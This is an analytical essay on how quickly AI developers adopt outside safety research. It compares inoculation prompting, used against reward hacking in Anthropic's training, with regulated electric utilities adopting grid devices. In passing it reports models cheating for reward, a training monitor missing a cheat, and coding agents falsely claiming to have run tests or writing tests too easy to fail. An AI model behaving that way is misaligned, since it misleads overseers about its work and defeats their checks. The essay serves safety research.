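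A developer considering the technique in October 2025 had another reason to be cautious, because neither paper had tested it in reinforcement learning, where a model can discover new ways of cheating as it tries to earn rewards. At about the same time, Azarbal and colleagues, some of whom had also worked with Wichers, reported encouraging results from using a related method in reinforcement learning. But nobody outside the companies could test it on a frontier model's training.

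### From the papers to Claude

Anthropic did that work itself. MacDiarmid and colleagues applied inoculation prompting to cheating in production reinforcement learning in 2025, according to a summary in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026). In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 confirmed that the company had used the method in its "highest-risk settings". According to a footnote, these included, or at least resembled, some mathematics problems. Two months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) listed the technique among the protections used in training Claude Mythos Preview. Inoculation prompting had gone from publication to use in two successive models, the top of the adoption ladder, in about six months.

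Anthropic calls inoculation a "backup mitigation" for Mythos Preview. The company first tries to find and fix tasks that reward cheating, and monitors the model during training for any it has missed. Inoculation is meant to limit the damage from whatever those steps miss. This is a sensible way to use an imperfect technique, because the company doesn't have to rely on it alone to keep the model safe.

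Even a small addition can interfere with other safeguards. Anthropic tested its training monitor on a set of realistic cheats, and the monitor caught about 90 per cent of them often enough to raise a serious alarm. It missed one of the others because an inoculation prompt had described that cheat as permissible. Outside researchers who test inoculation by itself could not notice this problem.

Anthropic could adopt inoculation prompting quickly because the technique adds a sentence or so to a training prompt, needs no new data and doesn't slow the finished model, and customers never see the instruction. It therefore demanded little of Anthropic's engineers and gave competitors no obvious advantage. Two Anthropic employees had also helped write one of the papers, so the company had people who understood the method well. It still had to find out whether a method designed for fine-tuning would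 work in reinforcement learning. Cohen and Levinthal thought a firm needed to do this sort of research to use other people's ideas.

Later research suggests that some caution was justified. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* cites evidence that the technique protects only partly against cheating in reinforcement learning. It also cites an argument by Maxime Riché and Niels Warncke, two of Tan's co-authors, that part of the apparent benefit comes from training with any fixed prompt and then testing without it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies for emergent misalignment can hide it, so that it reappears only in particular contexts.

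Researchers have already proposed repairs. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes mixing in clean examples with many different prompts, some neutral, some irrelevant and some denying the bad trait, to narrow the range of prompts that bring out the bad behaviour as far as possible. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) combines the two techniques followed here. It teaches the model an invented term during midtraining and then uses the term in prompts to keep bad behaviour separate from the model's normal conduct. Related cues nearby can still bring the behaviour back. If Anthropic wants to keep the technique, it will have to decide which of these repairs is worth testing, which will take more work than adding the original sentence did.

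### Who gets the credit

The two papers have very different authors. Wichers and Ebtekar were Anthropic fellows and did the research with colleagues as part of the fellowship programme. Their nine co-authors were two Anthropic employees, one person from Redwood Research, one from the research centre Constellation, and five members of ML Alignment and Theory Scholars, a training programme for safety researchers. Three of those five built the first working demonstration.

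Tan and colleagues were nearly all outsiders. They did the work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a nonprofit, with grants from three funders. Some were also affiliated with University College London, McGill University or Britain's AI Security Institute, which lists their paper among its own research. They had a link to Anthropic through Samuel Marks, one of the Anthropic employees on the other paper, whom they thanked for comments.

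The two groups discovered that they were testing the same idea, and Tan suggested the name that both then used. Some of the evidence for the idea came from earlier in 2025, when Tan, Warncke and others found that training on insecure code did much less harm to a model's general behaviour if the user in the examples wanted the code for teaching. Both groups later recognised this in their papers as a kind of inoculation.

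Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 attributes the method to the company's own study of reinforcement learning and links to the fellows' account. That fairly describes where Anthropic got the version it used, but anyone who relied on it alone would miss the outsiders who had noticed the effect and named the technique. Readers who knew only Tan and colleagues' paper, however, might wrongly conclude that Anthropic had adopted an outside invention.

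These projects are better judged by how much sooner developers used the technique because several groups were working on it. Asking what would have happened without a particular project, as funders often do, is misleading here because it makes each project look unnecessary. Without Tan and colleagues, Anthropic would probably still have learned of the technique from its fellows, and without the fellows, it could have read Tan and colleagues' paper. With neither project, Anthropic might have started much later. If the groups' work led developers to use the technique six months sooner, the groups could share the credit for six months of safer training.

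The case also can't show whether Anthropic would have treated a technique that came only from outsiders equally well. An insider group and an outsider group proposed the same idea in the same month, but once Anthropic had the idea from its own fellows, it had no separate decision to make about Tan and colleagues' version. Adoption by a developer with no employees on either paper would be much better evidence.

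### What two success stories leave out

These cases disprove the strongest claims about the adoption problem. A developer can take a new safety technique from a paper to a frontier model within months, and people outside the company can help create it. The cases also show that useful ideas can come from work with small models and ordinary customer access. But they are a poor basis for estimating outsiders' usual chances.

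Both techniques are changes to training data or prompts that take little work to adopt. Developers probably prefer such techniques, but we can't tell that from a list of successes. Suppose five outside techniques have reached frontier models, four that took little work to adopt and one that took a lot. At least two very different histories could have produced this list.

| | Cheap techniques proposed | Cheap techniques adopted | Costly techniques proposed | Costly techniques adopted |
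|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers favour cheap techniques | 20 | 4 (20%) | 20 | 1 (5%) |
| Developers ignore cost | 80 | 4 (5%) | 20 | 1 (5%) |

Making a technique cheaper greatly improves its chances of adoption in the first history but makes no difference in the second, where cheap techniques dominate the list only because researchers propose more of them. Both histories produce the same successes, so telling them apart requires looking at the techniques that developers did not adopt.

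Developers have little reason to publish their failures. A company gains some credit when it announces safer models, but a report on something that didn't work takes time and may make the company look careless about safety. A technique that an engineer abandoned after a week, or that nobody tried, will usually leave no record.

The two cases are also a poor test of the argument about competition. Neither technique makes a model noticeably slower, more expensive to run or less helpful to customers, so Anthropic gave up little by using them. An outside technique that added a fifth to computing costs would be a much better test, particularly if rivals refused to use it. Anthropic adopted both techniques, and it publishes unusually detailed accounts of its safety training. Other developers may have adopted similar techniques without announcing it, or tried them and abandoned them.

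OpenAI's post is valuable for this reason, although its result was disappointing. With a few dozen such accounts, covering techniques that require many resources as well as those that require few, researchers could estimate how often developers try outside techniques and learn why they drop them.

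## Regulated electric utilities as a comparison

AI developers seldom explain why they didn't adopt a technique, but electric utilities often have to because public commissions review their spending. Researchers have also studied for decades why utilities are slow to adopt new equipment. A regulated utility is an electricity company, usually a local monopoly, whose prices and profit a public commission controls. In the United States, state commissions regulate investor-owned utilities, while most utilities owned by cities or by their own customers set their own prices.

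### Inventions that only a utility can use

The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E) is an American government agency that funds very early-stage energy inventions. Congress created it in 2007 on the model of DARPA, the defence research agency. *Grid Power Flow Control and Optimization* (Heidel, 2013) reports that it received its first $400 million in 2009 and between $180 million and $275 million a year from 2011 to 2013. POWER's *ARPA-E Summit Takes the Pulse of Energy Technology Innovation* gives the average award as $2–3 million over several years and reports that a sizeable gap usually remains between the end of a grant and commercial use.

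Grid inventions are hard to bring to market because utilities are often the only customers. A better battery can also go into a car or a phone, but a device that changes how power flows through a high-voltage line is useful only to the company that runs the line. Inventors funded by DARPA can hope to sell to the armed forces, but ARPA-E, its counterpart for energy, doesn't control the companies that own most of the American grid.

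The United States has more than 3,000 electric utilities, according to the National Academies' *The Power of Change* (2016). Most are small, and investor-owned companies take 60 per cent of the industry's revenue. An inventor can offer a device to many utilities, but each line has only one operator, and if that operator refuses, nobody else can install the device there.

### Why utilities adopt slowly

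Utilities earn their profit mainly on what they build. A commission works out the utility's running costs, adds a return on the capital it has invested, and sets prices to cover the total:

revenue = *C* + *s* × *K*.

Here *C* is running costs, *K* is the value of the capital on which the utility may earn a return (the "rate base"), and *s* is the allowed rate of return. If raising capital costs the utility a rate *r*, its extra profit is (*s* − *r*) × *K*. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in 1962 that when *s* is greater than *r*, a regulated firm has a reason to use more capital than the cheapest method requires.

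Suppose a utility is allowed to earn 10 per cent on the capital it invests and pays 7 per cent for that capital. It can relieve a crowded line equally well by building another for $100 million or by installing a $20 million device. In the first year, the new line would bring $3 million in extra profit and the device $600,000. Customers would be better off with the device, but the utility would make five times as much from the line. Software and services may be even less profitable for the utility than the device, because it often has to count them as running costs, on which it earns no return.

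This incentive has limits. A utility keeps any savings it makes between price reviews, so it has some reason to economise, and a commission can refuse to pay for a line it considers wasteful.

That power to refuse creates a different problem for new equipment, because utilities often can't be sure of recovering what they spend. Commissions commonly ask whether an investment was "prudent" and whether the equipment is "used and useful", and a novel device can fail either test. *Adoption of smart grid technologies by electric utilities* (Dedrick, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2014) reports that in many states the utility has to invest before it learns whether it has passed. One utility told the researchers it had cancelled a pilot project after its commission approved only a third of the price increase it had asked for. Another said it worked well with the same commission, so a utility's relationship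 with its regulator may matter as much as the written rules.

Failure also costs a utility more than success earns it. Suppose a new device costs $10 million and has an 80 per cent chance of working. If it works, customers save $30 million after paying for the device, and the utility earns $1 million more than its financing costs. If it fails, the commission makes the utility bear the whole $10 million. The utility can therefore expect to lose $1.2 million (0.8 × $1 million − 0.2 × $10 million), although customers can expect to gain $24 million (0.8 × $30 million). The utility would break even only if the device had about a 91 per cent chance of working.

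Utilities' duty to provide reliable power adds to this caution. American customers have power 99.97 per cent of the time on average, losing it for less than three hours a year. A software failure that left operators unaware of the state of the network contributed to the 2003 blackout, which affected more than 50 million people and cost about $6 billion. Some states fine utilities that miss their reliability targets, but Dedrick and colleagues found that states rarely reward utilities that exceed them. Equipment also has to last. Leila Madrone, whose company makes mechanisms that turn solar panels towards the sun, told the ARPA-E meeting that customers expect 30 years of service from a product that may have only one year of data.

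Commissions have their own reasons to prefer proven equipment. Their main duty is to protect customers from high prices, and early versions of a technology usually cost more and fail more often. Monast and Adair, in *Completing the Energy Innovation Cycle*, call this added cost and risk the "innovation premium". They cite official estimates that electricity in 2018 would cost $135.50 per megawatt-hour from a coal plant that captured its carbon, about twice the $67.10 from an ordinary gas plant. As an example of the risk, Duke Energy, one of America's largest utilities, had to take an advanced coal plant in Indiana offline six days after declaring it operational because some fans were damaged.

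One utility's customers pay the premium for a new technology, although everyone can benefit from what is learned. The cost of installing scrubbers, which remove sulphur from a coal plant's exhaust, fell by 13 per cent with each doubling of worldwide capacity, so early buyers made them cheaper for later ones. A state commission has little reason to make its own residents pay to lower costs for buyers elsewhere. When a utility serving Virginia and West Virginia proposed an advanced coal plant, West Virginia's commission approved it, partly because the state favoured such technology. Virginia's commission refused, comparing approval to writing a blank cheque.

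Monast and Adair drew on eleven commission cases and were struck by how rarely utilities had proposed new technology. They think one likely reason is that utilities don't spend time on projects their commissions will probably reject. Counting formal refusals therefore understates how much regulation discourages new technology. The same may be true inside an AI developer, where an engineer who expects the release team to reject an outside technique may never suggest it.

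SEPA's *Emerging Technology*, a survey by an industry association, supports the emphasis on regulation. Among responding businesses, 41 per cent named regulation as a barrier to new technology, more than any other barrier. Businesses that sell to utilities may find it easier to blame the regulator than their own products, so the figure is better evidence of what the industry believes than of what causes the delay.

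### Little research, uneven adoption

Utilities spend about 0.2 per cent of their revenue on research and development, less than a tenth of the average for the American economy. Anuja Ratnayake, a director at Duke Energy, told a Senate subcommittee that the company had spent just over $30 million on research the previous year (Ratnayake, 2017). Duke also planned to invest $25 billion in its grid over ten years, so its research budget was just over 1 per cent of its planned average annual spending on the grid. Ratnayake described utilities as "integrators and optimizers of proven, commercialized technology" and contrasted them with Silicon Valley technology companies.

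Utilities do little research, and manufacturers of turbines, transformers and control systems have done most of the inventing instead. This worked well while utilities bought familiar kinds of equipment from familiar suppliers. It works less well for unfamiliar equipment, because utilities that do so little research lack the expertise to judge it.

The smart grid is a good test because building it meant that utilities had to adopt computing and communications technology from outside their industry. Smart meters record electricity use at short intervals and report it automatically, and other equipment detects faults and redirects power around them. Dedrick and colleagues interviewed 20 people at 12 American utilities and identified 16 factors that affected adoption. Nine of the 12 had installed smart meters, but only five had adopted automated control of their local networks or systems for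 managing power cuts.

A likely reason for the difference is who benefits. A utility with smart meters no longer has to send people out to read them, and several interviewees said that such savings made the investment easy to justify. Shorter power cuts mostly benefit customers, and a utility may get nothing for providing them.

The interviews also suggest that ownership and competition affect adoption. Some city-owned utilities said they could make investments whose benefits were hard to measure, because they had no shareholders to satisfy and needed no regulator's approval. A Texas company that competed with about 40 others to sell electricity to households said it regularly introduced new services. The utilities that had adopted the most technology often credited a determined senior manager or earlier experience with similar equipment. These are the impressions of a few people, and the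 researchers chose most of the companies because they were early adopters or had won federal grants. A survey of 217 utilities in *Adoption of Smart Grid Technologies* (Dedrick and Zheng, 2015) also found that adoption was uneven.

Utilities can adopt new technology faster when they have enough financial incentive. Smart meters rose from 4.7 per cent of American electricity meters in 2007 to 70.8 per cent in 2021, according to Luong (2024), in *Innovating Smart Grid*. Congress provided about $4.5 billion for modernising the grid as part of its 2009 economic stimulus. The subsidy was not the only reason for the increase, because the meters also saved utilities money. They spread despite the regulatory system that had slowed other inventions.

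### One device from laboratory to grid

An invention with weaker incentives behind it can take a long time to be adopted, as shown by Smart Wires, a company that makes devices for steering power through the grid. Electricity divides among the available lines according to their reactance, which is how strongly each line opposes the current, so one line can be full while a neighbouring line has spare capacity.

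Suppose two lines connect the same two places and each can carry 150 megawatts. The first has a reactance of 2 units and the second has 3, so the first carries 60 per cent of the power. It reaches its limit when the two lines together carry 250 megawatts, although the second is then carrying only 100. A device that raised the first line's reactance to 3 would split the power equally, and the two lines could carry 300 megawatts without new wires.

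Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology published the basic idea between 2004 and 2007. According to Greentech Media's *Smart Wire Grid Wins First Customer for Its Power Flow Control*, the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, had supported the work since 2005. Scientific American's *Controlling the Path of Least Resistance with Smart Wires* reports that Smart Wires became one of the first start-ups in ARPA-E's grid programme. With ARPA-E's money, the company turned a prototype into a device ready for field trials in less than a year. The Tennessee Valley Authority tested the device on its lines between 2012 and 2014, and Southern Company, which owns utilities in the American South, prepared to install 42.

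The company then spent more than a decade proving its technology in Australia, South America and Europe before it won large American projects, according to Canary Media's *New projects aim to break US barriers to digitizing the grid*. Britain's National Grid has used the company's devices in England since 2020 and installed them at three substations.

Idaho National Laboratory's *Distributed Flexible AC Transmission Systems (D-FACTS), Advanced Power Flow Control* describes the later American installations. Central Hudson, a New York utility, ran a pilot in 2019 and installed 15 devices on a higher-voltage line in 2023. The utility says this made room for another 185 megawatts and cost about $10 million less than the conventional alternative. In 2025, Georgia Power, a subsidiary of Southern Company, installed 21 devices on two lines that it expected to become overloaded before it could finish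 ordinary upgrades. That was its first large installation, more than ten years after the trials in Tennessee. A Vermont utility began building its first installation in spring 2026 and expects to switch it on in summer 2027.

Part of the delay was ordinary development, since the devices Smart Wires sells now differ from the ones the Tennessee Valley Authority tested. Engineers also had good technical questions, because several devices on one network can interfere with one another and planners don't yet have standard methods for coordinating them. Smart Wires is the main supplier, so a utility that buys the devices depends on one company for equipment it may want to keep for 20 to 40 years.

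Idaho National Laboratory nevertheless considers weak incentives the most important cost-related obstacle. A utility that gets more power through an existing line usually earns no more, and gives up the profit it could have made on a new line. Customers gain instead. Crowded lines cost American consumers an estimated $20.8 billion in 2022 by keeping cheaper electricity from reaching buyers. The case is strong evidence that a successful demonstration isn't enough to get a technology adopted when the buyer doesn't share in the benefits.

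Outsiders also have difficulty showing how large those benefits would be. Many utilities do not share data on where their lines are congested, just as AI developers do not share their weights and training data, so an inventor may be unable to calculate how much a device would save.

### Britain pays its networks to experiment

Until 1990 a state-owned monopoly generated electricity and ran the high-voltage network in England and Wales. The government then broke it up and privatised it. *Why and How to Subsidise Energy R+D* (Jamasb and Pollitt, 2015) describes how the new companies' research collapsed and their patents then fell sharply. Research spending by electricity companies across the European Union also fell, from €3,774 million in 1985 to €1,063 million in 2004 after inflation, a drop of 72 per cent, while their equipment suppliers went on spending about €7,900 million a year.

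Competition probably caused much of the decline. Kim and colleagues, whom Jamasb and Pollitt cite, studied 70 generating companies in 15 countries and found less research where governments had opened electricity markets further. But governments were also cutting their own energy research, and some of the lost spending may not have achieved much. *Deregulation and R&D in Network Industries*, an earlier paper by Jamasb and Pollitt, found that research productivity appeared to have improved even as spending fell.

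The Texas company's enthusiasm for new services is consistent with this. Competition can make a company quicker to adopt things its customers will notice and less willing to pay for research that may help its rivals in 15 years. AI developers have behaved similarly, quickly adopting training on human preferences but holding off on text watermarks until there was a law.

Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, responded by setting money aside for innovation in local electricity networks, which had remained monopolies. From 2005, its Innovation Funding Incentive let these companies recover up to 90 per cent of their spending on innovation from customers, within a limit of 1 per cent of turnover. A company with a turnover of £300 million that spent £2 million on eligible projects could get back £1.8 million.

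If a guarantee of this sort made customers bear 90 per cent of the cost of a failure, the utility in the earlier example would risk losing $1 million on the $10 million device instead of the full $10 million. Its expected gain would be $600,000 (0.8 × $1 million − 0.2 × $1 million), so it would have a reason to try the device. Customers would still expect to come out well ahead, because their one-in-five chance of losing $9 million is an expected loss of $1.8 million, against an expected gain of $24 million.

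Ofgem added a larger scheme, the Low Carbon Networks Fund, for 2010 to 2015. It offered up to £500 million in two tiers (Pollitt 2014, *Why and How to subsidise Energy R+D?*). In the first, companies could recover part of the cost of small projects as they went along. In the second, they competed each year for up to £64 million for a few large projects chosen by a panel of experts. Ofgem intended all the network companies to learn from the projects, including those that hadn't taken part.

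Research spending by the local networks recovered from a very low level, and Jamasb and Pollitt attribute this directly to the regulator. The companies still produced hardly any patents, but this is less disappointing than it sounds because the schemes mostly paid them to try nearly finished equipment that manufacturers had invented. Outside AI safety researchers would welcome a similar fund that paid AI developers to try their techniques. Neither spending nor patents measure how much of the equipment the companies kept using after the trials, which matters most for adoption.

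Pollitt also thinks electricity customers were the wrong people to pay for energy research. A charge on electricity bills takes a larger share of a poor household's income than of a rich one's, and the benefits may be decades away or go to the economy as a whole. Pollitt therefore favours funding public energy research from general taxation.

### Research that utilities share

American utilities have long funded joint research through the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit. Suppose a test costs $5 million and its results are worth $1 million to each of 20 utilities. No utility would pay for the test alone, but if all 20 split the cost equally, each pays $250,000 and gains a net $750,000.

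Two conditions made joint research easier for utilities than for most companies, according to the National Academies' *The Persistent Underinvestment in Electric Power Innovation*. Most members of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) had their own territories and didn't compete for customers, so they could share results without helping a rival or worrying much about antitrust law. Their regulators also usually let them pass the cost of the research on to customers. Both conditions weakened when states began opening their electricity markets to competition in the 1990s. Industry funding for electricity research fell by a third in four years, and EPRI had to shrink and rely more on small, short projects.

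Pooled research can also connect inventors with buyers. ARPA-E signed an agreement with EPRI and Duke Energy to look for ways to test and use inventions ARPA-E had funded. The agreement allowed for similar partnerships with other utilities (North American Windpower, *ARPA-E, EPRI And Duke Energy Sign Deal To Study Energy Storage*). EPRI is also leading the project that will install Smart Wires' devices between New York and Vermont. The project includes studies of how wider use of the devices would benefit the national grid (Smart Wires, *SmartValves Included in Two New Projects Awarded Under the DOE's GRIP Program*, 2023).

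Shared tests save money only if each buyer trusts them. Latitude Media's *How far have we really come on grid modernization* quotes a complaint from companies that have completed ten pilots and wonder whether they must run one with each of the 3,000 utilities. Some repetition is reasonable because networks differ, but a utility can also ask for another pilot to politely put off a decision.

### Relaxing the rules for a trial

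A regulatory sandbox lets a company try something new for a limited time under modified rules. For example, a utility commission might approve a trial through a shorter process, or promise in advance that the utility can recover its costs even if the trial fails. Financial regulators borrowed the term from programming in the 2010s, and energy regulators followed in Ontario in 2016 and in Britain and Singapore in 2017 (Relf, 2025, *Deploying Regulatory Sandboxes to Support Grid Resilience*).

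Relf, a researcher at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, recommends deciding before a trial begins how the regulator will judge it and what will happen if it succeeds. The second decision is easy to neglect. Utilities have run pilots for many years, but Relf observes that these typically haven't led to transformative change. A sandbox can do harm if a regulator uses it instead of changing the rule that caused the problem.

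There is still little evidence on results. The laboratory published a fuller study in July 2025, which CleanTechnica's *Regulatory Sandboxes and Other Processes to Expedite Utility Adoption* (2025) describes as covering the value utilities have delivered to customers through such schemes. But a list of successful trials can't establish how many would have happened anyway. That would require comparing similar utilities with and without a sandbox.

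Regulators can also require utilities to consider a technology. Since 2024, the US federal energy regulator has required companies that plan long-distance power lines to evaluate devices like those made by Smart Wires in their long-term plans, and Minnesota, Virginia and California have passed similar laws. Utilities can still reject the devices, and the requirement doesn't make them more profitable, so a reluctant utility may keep refusing and just explain its reasons better.

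### How far AI developers resemble utilities

None of these energy studies compares utilities with AI developers, though Ratnayake's remark about Silicon Valley comes closest. The comparison in the table is therefore an inference from two separate bodies of evidence.

| | Regulated utilities | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Who can install an invention | Only the company that runs the line | Only the company that trains the model, if the technique changes the weights |
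| Main fear | Cutting off customers | Damaging the model's other abilities |
| Proof they want | Operation on a real network | Results on a model of production size |
| Rivals | Usually none for the network | Several |
| Profit | A commission sets the allowed return | No set return and no guarantee |
| Own research | About 0.2 per cent of revenue | Large research teams |
| Life of the product | Decades | Often months before the next model |
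| Who pays for a failed trial | Customers or shareholders, as the commission decides | The developer |

An ARPA-E inventor and an AI safety researcher often have the same complaint, for the reasons in the top three rows. Each can show that something works in a laboratory but needs the buyer's own system to show that it works in practice. The buyer's caution is partly sensible in both cases, because a new part can disturb a system that many people rely on.

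The number of buyers may matter less than the incentives they share. America has thousands of electric utilities and only a handful of frontier AI developers, yet it is the utilities that have a reputation for adopting new technology slowly. Most large utilities have the same reason to refuse an invention, because their regulatory commissions reward them in similar ways, so having many potential buyers helps an inventor very little. Similarly, splitting the leading AI developers into 50 companies wouldn't speed up the adoption of a safety technique that none of them had a reason to use.

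AI developers should adopt new techniques much faster than utilities because they replace their models much sooner than utilities replace equipment. A utility that buys a bad device may be stuck with it for decades, whereas a developer can leave a bad technique out of its next model. A developer can also test a changed copy of a model without putting customers at risk, and then try it on a small part of its traffic, as Google DeepMind did with its watermark. Inoculation prompting was in Anthropic's models within about six months of publication, while Smart Wires needed more than a decade to get from its first trials to large American projects. This gap is consistent with faster adoption by AI developers, but these are only two cases, and a prompt is far easier to install than a device on a high-voltage line.

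Short product lives also make adoption less likely to last. Once Central Hudson's devices are installed on the line, they will probably stay there unless somebody decides to remove them. An AI developer has to build its safeguards into each new model, and a change of priorities or a mistake can leave any safeguard out.

AI developers have another advantage over utilities because their own researchers can repair a promising method that doesn't quite work, as Google did with probes. Having researchers also makes developers harder to sell to. A utility that wants a power-flow device has to buy one, but a developer that likes an outside technique can build its own version and may already be working on a rival.

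AI developers' incentives differ from utilities' mainly because developers compete for customers and regulators don't cap their profits. A developer with a better model can charge more and win customers from its competitors, while a utility with a better device usually can't do either. But when a technique mainly benefits the public, a developer may have as little reason to adopt it as a utility has to relieve a congested power line. Research on utilities is therefore a better guide to techniques that only reduce risk than to techniques that customers would pay for.

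### Which remedies carry over

The idea behind Britain's innovation funds would work inside an AI company without a regulator. A developer short of implementation capacity could reserve a small share of its engineers' time for outside techniques. If 50 engineers each work 46 weeks a year, 2 per cent of their time is 46 engineer-weeks, enough for one ambitious project of 40 engineer-weeks that a busy team would otherwise keep putting off. A panel that included people from outside the company could choose the projects, as Ofgem's panel did.

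The developer would have to protect the reserve when a launch was running late. The companies Ofgem regulates had no reason to divert their innovation money, because they could recover it only by spending it on innovation. An AI developer can move its engineers to other work at any time, so a public commitment with yearly figures would protect the reserve better than an internal promise.

Pooled testing would be harder for AI developers because, unlike EPRI's members, they are rivals. They could organise it through the Frontier Model Forum, but each would worry about revealing how its models work. They could reduce this problem by testing techniques on a large open-weight model that none of them owns and sharing all the results. Each company would still need a shorter test on its own model, much as utilities still want to try a device on their own lines.

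The most useful lesson is probably to fund demonstrations at scale. ARPA-E found that inventors who receive grants are often still far from having a customer, so it sought agreements with a utility and a testing organisation. The Department of Energy has also paid half the capital cost of one project that will use Smart Wires' devices in the Northwest. Governments and charities that fund AI safety research could similarly set aside money for computing and engineers to test their most promising techniques on a production-sized model. They could agree with a developer beforehand on what result would justify using a technique, which would make it harder to end a successful trial without deciding whether to use it.

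A duty to consider outside techniques could also carry over from utility regulation. A law might require developers to say which published methods they had evaluated for a serious risk and why they rejected any. These disclosures would give researchers some of the information they now lack, although companies might give vague answers or withhold details that could help attackers.

Other remedies depend on a regulator that can pass costs to customers. Ofgem could promise network companies 90 per cent of their money back because their customers had no other network to use, and state commissions could let utilities charge customers for EPRI's research for the same reason. No commission sets the price of Claude or Gemini, and a developer that raised its prices to cover failed safety trials could lose business to one that didn't.

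A government could protect AI developers from the cost of trying outside techniques only by paying for the trials itself, through grants or tax relief. Requiring every developer to run the trials would keep a careful company from losing customers to a careless one, but each developer would still have to pay for its own. Pollitt's objection to charges on electricity bills supports using public money, since most people who would benefit from safer AI aren't customers of any particular developer.

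## How outside researchers raise the chance of adoption

Outside researchers can choose what to work on and in what form to offer it, though they can't give a developer more engineers or change its incentives. Rohin Shah gave 80,000 Hours detailed advice on both choices, shortly after giving a talk called "How to theorize so empiricists will listen". The advice is for people who want a company to use their work almost immediately, and it rests on Shah's view that a developer can make only a few safety changes at a time.

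### Shah's advice

The first step is to ask someone at a developer whether the project would be useful, before putting much time into it. Shah thinks this is probably the most effective thing a researcher can do, and finds that surprisingly many people skip it. An employee may know that the company has already tried the idea, or that its software makes the idea impractical, which an outsider might take a year to discover. Shah gets too many emails to answer most of them properly, but says most people on the team would be fairly excited to talk, so it is better to write to someone who works on the problem than to the head of the team. If every researcher asked first, replying would take more time than developers' staff have.

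Next, the researcher should check that the developer cares about the problem. Shah thinks the safety community is fairly good at this but is still sometimes surprised, as it was when Google DeepMind showed no interest in jailbreaks.

The researcher should then offer either a solution or a way to measure the problem. Shah thinks work that only explains a phenomenon is worth doing, but a busy team is unlikely to use it unless it concerns one of the team's core problems. For instance, if a study found that models flatter people more in long conversations, the developer would still have to devise a remedy, but it could run a good test for flattery on its next model straight away.

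Most papers report whether a method solved the problem it was meant to solve. That matters most, but anyone who proposes a method should also measure how much computing it uses and how long it makes people wait, because a developer needs to know both. Shah thinks developers would probably rule out a safeguard that puts many steps between the model's answer and the user's screen. A method is also harder to adopt if several teams have to cooperate to build it, as they do when it both reads a model's internal signals and changes the software around the model.

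Finally, researchers should use the simplest method that works. Shah advises trying fairly hard to make the obvious approach work before turning to anything elaborate. Universities reward new and complicated methods, but a developer has to build whatever it adopts and keep it running.

Shah finds datasets, metrics, evaluations and monitors relatively easy for developers to adopt. Developers already train on many datasets, run many tests and operate monitors, so one team can often add a new dataset, test or monitor without redesigning anything. If each team independently has a 60 per cent chance of finding time for a new technique, one that needs a single team has a 60 per cent chance of getting built, and one that needs three teams has a 22 per cent chance.

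A dataset can still have side effects. Shah would find a dataset fairly compelling if it improved a relevant score by a decent amount without worsening three other measures where harm seemed likely. A university group can run these checks on an open-weight model.

Nobody has tested whether researchers who follow this advice get more of their work adopted, but the advice is consistent with the quick adoption of inoculation prompting, a very simple method.

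### One proposal, before and after

Suppose a university group wants to stop coding agents from claiming to have tested their code when they haven't. It plans to train a network to detect signs of a false claim in the agent's activations. A second program would compare the network's output with a log of the agent's actions and make the agent rewrite any suspicious report before the user saw it. The group expects to spend 18 months on the project and then publish a paper.

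Before starting, the group talks to an engineer at a developer, who confirms that false reports are a nuisance and that the company has no good measure of how common they are. The engineer doubts, however, that anyone would accept a delay of several seconds. The group then tries the obvious method, a short script that checks whether the log contains the tests the agent says it ran. The script works nearly as well as a prototype of the network.

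| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer receives | A paper and research code | An evaluation with 400 tasks, and a monitor |
| False reports caught | 88% | 81% |
| False alarms on honest reports | Not measured | 1% |
| Extra computing | 12% | Less than 0.1% |
| Delay for the user | 4 seconds | None, because the monitor alerts staff afterwards |
| Teams needed | Three | One |

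If the developer had a 3 per cent chance of using the first version and a 30 per cent chance of using the second, the first would catch an expected 2.6 of every 100 false reports and the second 24.3. The first version would need about a 28 per cent chance of adoption to catch as many.

A drawback of the revision is that an agent can deliberately make a test too easy to fail, and the log will show no sign of this. The script can't detect it, although the network might have.

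### Partial insiders

An outside researcher who already works with a developer can more easily ask its employees for advice. Such a researcher may be a partial insider, someone who isn't employed by the developer but has some of its staff's access, information or influence. A partial insider might see a model's activations, know what the company plans to train next, or be able to argue with the people who make the decisions. They may also have fewer of the ties that can discourage employees from criticizing the company, such as shares and friendships at work. A researcher who thinks a project is suitable only for employees can ask which of their advantages it needs, and whether an outsider could get those without taking a job.

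Fellowships are the most organised route. Anthropic's fellows spend four months on a project, with about $15,000 a month for computing. Anthropic explains that mentors pitch ideas and fellows choose among them, so each fellow starts with a problem that somebody at the company cares about. Fellows mainly use open models and publicly available services, according to Anthropic's notice for its May and July 2026 cohorts. OpenAI (2026) offers a similar pilot from September 2026 to February 2027, with a stipend, mentors and credits for using its models, but no access to internal systems.

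More than 200 people have taken part in Anthropic's programme since early 2025. Over 65 per cent have published work from it, and over 35 per cent of fellows from past cohorts have joined the company full-time. The earlier notice gave higher figures: over 80 per cent had produced papers and over 40 per cent had received a full-time offer. The lower figures don't necessarily mean worse results, because a fellow can write a paper without publishing it or turn down an offer.

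None of these figures measures adoption, but Anthropic describes one clear case. A fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks from only a handful of examples, and the work became a key component of the stricter safeguards Anthropic uses for its more capable models. The company also hires fellows from the programme who can put such methods into practice, though this reduces the number of independent researchers.

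Joint papers are less formal. Anthropic completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators in the year before it launched the fellowship in 2024. A co-author on the staff may be able to run an experiment on a closed model and share the result, so the outsider doesn't need direct access. But the outsider gives up sole control over what to publish and may have to wait for the company to review the paper. A researcher with a good result on an open-weight model could start by asking an employee to help repeat it on a closed one, since a small project lets both sides find out whether they work well together.

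On a secondment, a researcher works temporarily inside a developer while remaining employed elsewhere. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a three-week secondment at Anthropic, where a METR researcher had access to internal systems. An Anthropic employee had proposed it, so one interested employee can be enough to start a placement. In October, METR announced another three-week project, in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research worked on OpenAI's systems. Both placements were for testing, but someone who makes safety techniques could use the same arrangement to learn why a method doesn't fit a company's software.

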